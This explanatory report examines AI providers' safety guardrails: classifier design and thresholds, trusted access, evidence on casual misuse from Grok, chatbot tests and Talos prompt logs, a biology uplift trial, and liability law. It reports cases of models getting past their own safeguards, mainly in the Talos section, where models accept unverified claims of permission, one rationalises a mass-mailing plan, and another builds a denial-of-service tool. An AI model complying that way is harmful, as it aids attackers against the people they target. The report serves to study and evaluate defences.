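# AI providers' safety guardrails: what they protect, and whether they work as security controls

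## What are provider guardrails, and how do they decide what to block?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and computer code, then write answers to whatever a user types. Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train these models and sell access to them over the internet. The training text covers subjects such as chemistry, medicine and computer security, so a model that helps a hospital secure its network can also help someone break into it. Specialists call such help dual use.

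Guardrails are the measures a provider uses to stop its model from giving harmful help. Providers use refusal training to teach the model itself to decline certain requests. They also use safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. Providers also review accounts and past conversations for signs of abuse.

### The disputed claim

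Many security practitioners believe that guardrails stop casual misuse and protect the provider from liability, but fail as security controls, the safeguards an organisation uses to reduce a security risk. Casual misuse is harmful use by someone who asks directly and makes little effort when refused. Practitioners expect a determined attacker, someone willing to spend time, skill or money, to get past the guardrails. The usual method is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its guardrails. Each of these three claims could be true or false independently of the others. A guardrail could stop nine amateurs in ten and still be of little use to a bank's security team, and no jailbreak test can show whether it helps the provider in court.

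Security vendors are the bluntest critics of provider guardrails. In Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026), Ray Canzanese, who directs the firm's threat research, argues that providers design guardrails to protect themselves, leaving security teams with too little protection and too much friction. Netskope sells its own guardrails. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers, whose firm Blue41 also sells AI security, calls guardrails "inherently fragile". He cites a joint study by researchers from several AI companies and ETH Zürich, but the defences he names from it are add-on filters from Meta, Palo Alto Networks and Google, not the full set of protections a provider runs around its own model. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reporting on researchers who got past the controls of 31 AI systems, described the guardrails of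 many systems as "more like suggestions than barriers".

Providers only partly dispute the criticism of their guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's combined safeguards make its Claude Fable 5 model very difficult to misuse, and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Department of Commerce body, tested them and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary of a government test, and it covers only one model. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that probably no AI model can be made fully jailbreak-proof. Its launch post for the model states that the goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Providers and their critics therefore agree that guardrails can be bypassed, but disagree about whether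 delay and detection are good enough, which depends largely on who is relying on them.

### The layers a request passes through

A request to a well-guarded model meets several imperfect checks, so that if one fails, another may still catch the problem. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is common across the industry. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reviews the main measures and their known limits. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives a similar list, from written policy and model training to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

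Under trusted access, providers loosen guardrails for users whose identity or purpose they have checked. These account checks happen before the user enters a prompt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and offers it to the public with strong guardrails. A small number of partners get the same underlying model with fewer guardrails, as Claude Mythos 5. Their September 2026 successors follow the same pattern, and Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 goes only to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences.

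Identity matters because a provider often cannot tell from the text of a request who sent it. A request to break into a server reads the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief. But an account check cannot show what an approved user will ask for next month, or whether someone else has taken over the login. Account checks also depend on what the provider knows about its customers. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, have no account layer.

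The input classifier checks the text of a request before the main model answers. It can stop an openly harmful question with little computation, but it cannot examine the answer, which does not exist yet, and it can judge the person's purpose only from the text. It also covers only the subjects its developers trained it on. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Blocking distillation plainly protects Anthropic's product, which gives some support to the vendors' suspicion about motive. The company's stated reason is that a copied model could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. The cyber classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud and scams, although separate classifiers cover some of the harms they leave out.

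The next layer is the trained model itself. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of proper refusals or rewarding it for declining. The model then applies this training to the whole conversation, including any purpose the user states, but it cannot verify that purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, even though Opus 5 is in a lower capability tier. The Frontier Model Forum treated the reliability of refusal training as an open question in 2025.

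Developers can go further and filter the training text to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, but the Forum acknowledges that this has limits. Much of the relevant science is dual use, so thorough filtering would make the model much less useful for legitimate work. A model may also develop a dangerous ability from harmless material, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the conversation.

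The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. Like the input classifier, it checks only one side of the exchange, so it can miss a harmful passage that looks innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) try to fix this with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to allow, which the developers use to generate training examples.

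Paid testers attacked the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability when it drew out answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older pair of separate filters let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier let through 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The improvement is plausible, but chance alone could account for it, since the old rate would have produced only about four in that many queries. The two systems were also guarding different models. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

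Log review happens after the model has answered. It is the only layer that can compare many conversations, so only it can detect an attack spread over many requests that each look unremarkable. It comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it needs records. Anthropic decided to keep all traffic for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or higher capability. This is a problem for business customers with strict confidentiality rules. Anthropic's answer, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is to run misuse detection on records that stay in cloud storage the customer controls. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, this should be broadly available later in the autumn of 2026, and until then eligible customers have zero data retention on Fable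 5 and 5.1. Taken literally, that term means there is little of their traffic to review for now.

Layers of filtering protect better when they fail on different requests. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. Cunningham and colleagues tested one pair, a conventional classifier and a probe, which is a simple statistical test on the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. Their scores agreed less often than those of two conventional classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. This supports layering, at least when the layers work on different information.

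### From a score to a decision

A safety classifier gives each exchange a score, which can be read as an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system blocks exchanges that score at or above it and allows the rest.

A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. If *t* is lowered, the system blocks everything it blocked before and more, so false negatives can only go down and false positives can only go up. Raising *t* does the opposite, so for a given classifier, no choice of *t* reduces both.

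An invented example shows the tradeoff between catching harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. A classifier screens a million requests, of which 200 are harmful. At one threshold it blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, about 1,000, and catches 180 of the harmful ones. At a lower threshold it blocks 1% of the harmless requests, about 10,000, and catches 196. The lower threshold catches 16 more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, more than 500 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single missed request could do. It would be absurd for rude jokes and perhaps sensible for pathogens. Even at the higher threshold, most blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

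Developers may set the threshold by first deciding how many refusals they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers over WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of them. The share of attacks that gets through then depends on that threshold. The refusal rate can also differ on other traffic. When set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the older pair of filters refused 0.073% of requests in Anthropic's production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

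Newer systems use more than one threshold. In the final design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe scores every exchange as the answer unfolds. The score is a running average, so that one odd word does not trigger a block. If it passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

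Only this final score can lead to a refusal. A false alarm at the first threshold uses some computing time but the user never notices it, so the developers can set that threshold low. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, fewer than one in a hundred of those sent on. OpenAI's systems are similar, with a fast filter that identifies the topic followed by a slower one. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards also have two stages.

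A safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a provider deliberately sets its classifier to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin is partly meant to catch harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many of them shift the classifier's boundary only slightly and for one kind of request, so they unlock only requests inside the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic says that a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, also unlocks the requests beyond the margin.

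Guardrails with a safety margin also flag some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, at launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards. False positives can also increase after launch. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to close one reported bypass, it acknowledged that more harmless requests would be flagged during routine coding. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic apologised for having made some safeguards invisible. Anthropic added that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

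To block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, a provider needs a classifier that separates their scores more clearly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example. The model launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no before-and-after figure for false negatives, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better separation and how much from more lenient blocking.

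### Fable 5's four categories

Before setting a threshold, a provider has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic has published its decisions for cybersecurity in unusual detail, in a post that sorts requests into four categories. The examples below paraphrase items from the post's lists.

| Category | Example request | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Write ransomware | Block |
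| High-risk dual use | Develop an exploit for a penetration test | Block, until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | List the publicly reachable services of an organisation | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Analyse server logs after an incident | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic's top category covers uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware. The company admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited items, such as techniques for avoiding detection, but prohibits them anyway because they appear so often in real attacks. The high-risk dual-use category is harder to handle because it includes the daily work of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Their requests differ from a criminal's only in who is asking and under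 what authority, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for the general public and relies on trusted access to separate legitimate users from criminals.

Some boundaries also depend on what other companies' models can do. Finding a software flaw counted as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. A competitor's release of a better model could therefore move the same request from high-risk to low-risk. Anthropic has already changed this boundary once, with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026. That model allows all users to search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks the search in compiled programs, where the person looking is more often an outsider.

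When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system normally passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, rather than refusing. Since August, blocked biology requests have gone to Opus 5, but most cyber requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag still go to Opus 4.8. The aim is to remove uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic reports that its classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of cyber ability, and concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. This conclusion applies only to users whom the classifiers catch. Anyone who gets past them reaches the full model, so Anthropic tests resistance to jailbreaks separately.

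### Running cost and false positives

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the two-stage system. These are the latest detailed figures on computation and refusals, and they come from the company that built the system.

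The 0.05% figure is the share of all requests that the system would have refused in a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the classifier scored live requests without acting on them. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, that is close to a false positive rate. The fall from 0.38% compares the new system with the one published a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for their own tests, and against that version the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests, about 0.04%, but took much more compute to run. The final design's bigger gain is in reducing compute, not refusals.

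The 0.05% figure comes from classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions on an earlier model, not from Fable 5. Fable 5 launched with much wider coverage and a deliberately large safety margin. Anthropic said then that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, so up to 5% may have involved one. The two figures can't be converted into each other, because the first is per request and the second per session, and some of the fallbacks will have been justified. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says only that false positives are less frequent than at Fable 5's launch and more frequent than with Opus 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal outside test by seconds0, put harmless exam questions to Fable 5. It warns that the classifier runs on the provider's servers and that the provider can retune it at any time without changing the model, a caveat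 that applies to every such figure.

### Three planners who might rely on guardrails

People who argue about guardrails often have different decision-makers in mind. One is a provider or government trying to prevent misuse across a whole population of users. It can judge a guardrail by its total successes and failures. A provider can also change the blocking threshold, close accounts and read logs, so a guardrail that only slows attackers down may be worth having because it gives these other defenses time to work. The exception is harm on the scale of a biological weapon, where one miss could outweigh any number of successful blocks.

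The deployer, an organisation that builds on or uses a provider's model, worries about its own data, staff and systems. One of its concerns is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against the interests of the person using it. The deployer has no control over the provider's threshold for blocking, and usually learns of a block only through a refusal or a switch to another model. Netskope's complaint is mainly on behalf of deployers, whose risks are not the ones that providers' misuse classifiers are chiefly meant to reduce.

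Organisations that people might attack using AI, such as hospitals and water companies, may have no contract with any AI provider. They cannot inspect the guardrails, and the attacker chooses the model. It matters to them whether Fable 5.1 gives an intruder more help than Opus 4.8, but it also matters how much help the intruder could get from other models, including open-weight ones that run without any provider monitoring their use.

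## How much casual misuse do guardrails stop?

Guardrails could stop a great deal of casual misuse and leave hardly any record of it. When a model refuses a harmful request, the provider's logs record the refusal but not what the person did next. Some people give up, some were only curious and would never have acted on the answer, and others turn to a different chatbot or a search engine and may do the harm anyway. A count of blocked requests includes all three groups, so it doesn't measure how much misuse the guardrails prevented.

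To judge a guardrail, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they call the counterfactual. For the people a guardrail turns away, the comparison looks like this:

harms prevented = N × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people turned away, p₁ is the average chance that they would have caused harm with the model's help, and p₀ is the average chance that they cause it anyway. Only N appears in the provider's records. The provider can't observe p₁, because these people never got the help, and it rarely learns p₀, because what they did next happened elsewhere. N also includes false positives, people with harmless requests, and turning them away prevents no harm.

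Account bans have the same weakness as a measure. A provider could ban more accounts in 2026 than in 2025 because misuse grew, detection improved or the rules got stricter. Ban totals also count dangerous users as removed even though they remain free to act. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces a summary of one such case by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. OpenAI staff flagged a user whose ChatGPT activity suggested possible violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the user allegedly carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

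### Grok before and after the restrictions

Better evidence comes from cases where a provider left a guardrail out and later added it, because researchers can compare the same product before and after. The clearest recent case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, the social network xAI owns, users can ask Grok's public account to alter photographs that other people have posted. From late December 2025, they asked it in huge numbers to undress women, and sometimes children, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not have to bypass anything. By the definition used here, nearly all of this was casual misuse.

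Several groups tried to count the images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, got the total number of Grok's posted images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed everything Grok's account posted in one day, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). AI Forensics measured proportions, first in 20,000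 images from around the New Year and again two weeks later.

| Source | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Nine days before December 31 | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | All images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
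| CCDH, in The Decoder | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3.0 million (65%) |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images, likely of children | About 23,000 |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Share showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
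| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | Share showing people in minimal attire | Under 10% |

The three estimates of sexualised images range from about 160,000 to about 270,000 a day, which is fairly close given that the researchers counted different things. CCDH's total is the highest partly because it includes men and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so some of the three million may be users' edits of their own pictures. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the true total, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen it.

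Grok was already complying with requests to undress people before the fourteenfold jump at the end of December, so the jump does not measure the effect of removing a guardrail. Users had been making these requests in growing numbers throughout the month, and interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The amount of misuse that a missing guardrail allows can therefore change enormously within days.

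The January restrictions are more informative. On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users, and verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to practically all. In mid-January, X announced that nobody would be able to use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. By then, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had already dropped from about half to under 10%. That would mean at least 80% fewer such images even if Grok had kept producing as many images overall, and Conger and colleagues report that the total also fell significantly.

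Part of the fall may have other causes. The craze may have been fading, the backlash may have put some users off, and the paywall removed most of the audience before the ban on revealing images was public. AI Forensics writes only that the numbers suggest X had put some safeguards in place. But Conger and colleagues found direct evidence of blocking: after the mid-January change, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

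Oh's count gives some reason to doubt that most of the users Grok turned away made the pictures somewhere else. The other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour on the same day. Those sites were available all along, and they should have been far busier if people wanted the images badly enough to seek out a specialist site. Most Grok users seem to have made the images because it took one sentence in an app they already had open. For people like that, p₀ is low and even a crude block prevents a lot of misuse. This comparison probably overstates the gap between Grok and the other sites, because it covers only published images, and people also use undressing tools in private.

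Some of the misuse could easily move elsewhere, because the January restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content out of public view. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 Grok conversations on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The organisation's brief gives no comparable figure from before the restrictions, so the finding shows that users could still generate this content, but not whether anyone had moved from X to do so.

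An earlier shutdown gives more direct evidence on displacement. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, closed in 2025, soon after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares a request forum on the message board 4chan with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other forums used to estimate how many posts it would otherwise have received. Posts on the 4chan forum rose above that estimate in late April and kept rising through May, and most of them asked for sexual deepfakes. The paper attributes the increase to the shutdown and the vote. Its p-value is 0.100, the lowest possible in a comparison of ten forums, and a two-week 4chan outage in April makes the timing harder to interpret. Displacement looks likely, but the evidence is weak and concerns people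 who had already sought out a specialist forum, who are more committed than someone replying to a photo on X.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can avoid the problem of fading crazes by posing as users and putting the same requests to many products in the same weeks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes the best-known test of this kind, which CCDH ran with CNN in November and December 2025. Researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. According to ASIS International, the association for security professionals, the prompts contained clues to the user's intent, such as racist language.

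Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than not. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed programme, lists some of what the others provided, including places to buy weapons near a given location and the layouts of schools. It takes Claude's refusals as proof that effective guardrails are technically possible, which seems right for requests this blatant. But a boy whom Claude refused to help had a good chance of getting an answer from the next chatbot he tried.

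The percentages deserve some caution because CCDH chose the scenarios and decided what counted as help. Gizmodo judged the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still alarming. A web search would also find much of what the chatbots supplied, such as maps and shop locations, so the difference between p₁ and p₀ may be small for that kind of information.

A refusal can also dissuade the user. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses and often added a crisis or suicide prevention line. If this changes a teenager's mind, it lowers the chance of harm by any route, including through other chatbots, so both p₀ and p₁ in the formula fall. CCDH could not measure this effect because its attackers were fictional.

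Self-harm is harder for guardrails, because a teenager in trouble may never make an openly harmful request. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still rated the overall risk "unacceptable", because the chatbots could not safely handle the whole range of conditions that affect young people, from persistent anxiety to acute crises. A classifier trained to spot dangerous requests offers little help when a conversation gradually becomes harmful. Better Internet for Kids reports that in CCDH's tests of ChatGPT, 99% of responses prompted the user to continue the conversation. Continuing can be dangerous for a young person with mental health problems, and refusal rates don't measure that danger.

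These tests date from late 2025, and the companies have released newer models since. The age of the results matters most for the worst scores, because a provider that answered a 13-year-old's questions about attacking a school in 97% of cases can improve quickly if it decides to, as X's reversal over bikini pictures suggests.

### What criminals' prompt logs show

In August 2026, Talos, the threat-research arm of Cisco, which sells security products, published the strongest evidence against guardrails so far. AI coding tools save a log of each user's prompts on that user's machine. Talos gathered these logs from criminals and other suspicious users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, these people had accidentally exposed their logs online. Unlike jailbreak tests, the logs show real users pursuing their own goals when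 they believed nobody was watching.

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Most of the time a user simply claimed to have permission or to own the system in question, and the model went ahead without checking; Talos found no sophisticated tricks. One operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but accepted it after he replied that the people on the list were former users of his own service. It wrote that "the ethical question evaporates" and added an excuse he had not thought of, which his own data contradicted.

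In the most striking case, a user who knew little about programming wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many devices until it stops working. He told the model that he was testing the defences of his own home network, and after some questions it built what he asked for. Then he mentioned Android TVs, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. The model objected repeatedly after that, and he kept insisting that the devices were his own virtual machines, but he already had a basic working tool.

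The refusals came late but had some effect. The user couldn't fix the tool himself, and Talos observes that he now had to persuade the model again for every repair and could start making money from attacks only if he got it to comply. A provider that reviewed the whole conversation might also have closed the account at this stage, though Talos does not report whether this happened. Some of the criminals appeared to be using stolen company accounts, and banning those would mainly inconvenience the companies.

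What people achieved depended more on their skill than on guardrails. Novices produced things that technically worked, but they couldn't extend or repair them. One Portuguese-speaking user, whom Talos rates a junior to intermediate security tester, had a model build and run a password-guessing tool against a website. It tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. Experienced users built highly effective attack platforms. One set of tools ran campaigns without human supervision and broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign of refusals in that operation, so the people with the most to gain from a model were also the ones it refused least.

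These logs can't show how often guardrails stop casual misuse, because they come from people who made a mistake in hiding their tracks and, more importantly, kept using the tools. Someone who asked for ransomware and gave up after a refusal would have left only a few lines, which nobody had reason to collect. This is survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a coding assistant for criminal help, 900 stop at the first refusal and 100 talk their way past it. The guardrail has stopped 90% of them, but a researcher who later finds only the logs of the other 100 will see it fail every time. Talos's report describes individual cases and gives no refusal rate, so it is equally compatible with this scenario and with one in which hardly anyone gives up.

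The cases are also more mixed than the headline suggests. When novices asked for help probing companies' systems and described this as hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that firms pay for reported flaws, the models frequently required proof of permission first. The Portuguese-speaking user got refusals when he wanted to run a known exploit against a live website and when he asked for a fake form to collect passwords. Some of Talos's most alarming cases contain no evidence about guardrails. Talos recovered no conversation from a French-speaking operator who collected data from 54 systems, and it could not connect the recovered AI sessions to the building of a cryptocurrency-mining network that had reached 582 machines. A Spanish-speaking attacker got a refusal, argued at length, and then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly, so the refusal worked as its provider intended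 but did not prevent the work.

Even with these caveats, the study weakens the claim that guardrails stop casual misuse, at least in cybersecurity. Typing that one has permission takes almost no effort. If this usually works, guardrails stop only the people who don't think of it or can't be bothered. Models accept such claims partly by design. One user in the logs, apparently a genuine researcher, had a written list of the systems he was allowed to test, and his model cooperated without trouble as he catalogued more than 40 flaws. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living. He had still hoped for more protection, and he advised companies not to trust model guardrails.

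Such claims help users less on other subjects. No stated permission makes it acceptable to undress a child in a photograph or to help a 13-year-old plan a shooting, so a provider can refuse regardless of what users say about themselves. Grok's users did not need an excuse, and after X blocked bikini requests, it could have ignored claims of consent, which would have been hard to check. Guardrails against casual misuse should therefore work best where a request has no legitimate version, and worst in dual-use fields.

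### Blocking when the model adds little

Biology also has plenty of dual use, and the harm at stake is far greater. The best evidence here bears directly on p₁ and p₀. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

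The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and did so about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the group with the internet alone, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

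According to the trial's methods, the models did not have safety classifiers enabled. The methods mention only classifiers, so the refusal training was probably still in place, although tasks this harmless would seldom have triggered it. The trial therefore can't show whether guardrails stop novices. It estimates how much help classifiers could have taken away, which for these novices in mid-2025 was probably not much.

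Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 novices want to do something dangerous in a laboratory, that 1% would succeed with the internet alone, and that a guardrail blocks all of them from using the model. If the model would have multiplied their success rate by 1.4, the guardrail prevents about four successes. At the top of the trial's range it prevents about 16, and at the bottom it prevents none, because the model would have lowered their success rate. With a dangerous virus, preventing even four successes could justify a strict classifier and its false positives.

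The true figure could be much higher than the trial found. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the study would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. The paper warns against using its results as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, and it did not test trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

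The models have also improved. Participants struggled most where the AI gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and according to the paper, newer tools for biologists already make far fewer such errors. If a later model gets the sequences right, p₁ goes up while p₀, which depends on search engines and YouTube, stays roughly the same. An unchanged classifier that had little misuse to prevent in the summer of 2025 could then have a good deal to prevent.

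## Do guardrails help a provider that is sued for harm?

Even a guardrail that prevents little harm could help its provider in court. Dozens of plaintiffs, most of them suing OpenAI, are now testing that part of the practitioners' view. In July 2026, lawyers told a California judge that the number of suits alleging that ChatGPT guided people to suicide or other self-harm could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Another 41 suits concern the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Lawyers on both sides are using OpenAI's guardrails as evidence, but no court has yet decided in any of these suits whether the guardrails were good enough.

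### What someone suing a provider has to prove

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary, but the main claims are similar across states. To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, that the breach caused the harm, and that they suffered damage. Guardrails are relevant to duty, breach and causation, while damage is rarely in doubt when someone has died.

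Duty is hardest to establish when the chatbot's user hurts somebody else. US courts generally don't require a company to protect people from another person's crime unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. A provider that reviews flagged accounts can end up in a similar position because its staff may learn of a threat that nobody else knows about.

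To judge breach, courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. For a safety classifier, B includes the computing cost and the false positives. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers argue over the same three quantities.

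To prove causation, the plaintiff must first show that the harm would probably not have happened without the provider's failure. If the user would have found the same information through a search engine and acted on it, the claim may well fail. The plaintiff must also show that the failure is closely enough connected to the harm. Someone else's deliberate act can break that connection, but usually not if the provider should have guarded against that act.

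In a product liability case, the plaintiff argues that the product was defective, and if the claim is for strict liability, the maker's carefulness is no defence. A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Many other states require proof of a safer alternative design that the maker could reasonably have used. Plaintiffs could cite a guardrail that the provider had but did not switch on. They may also claim that the provider failed to warn users about dangers it knew of or should have known of. On-screen notices and crisis-line messages are relevant to this claim.

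These rules apply only to products. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that classifying a chatbot as a product would subject it to a well-developed body of law that some call highly punitive. Providers therefore resist that classification.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

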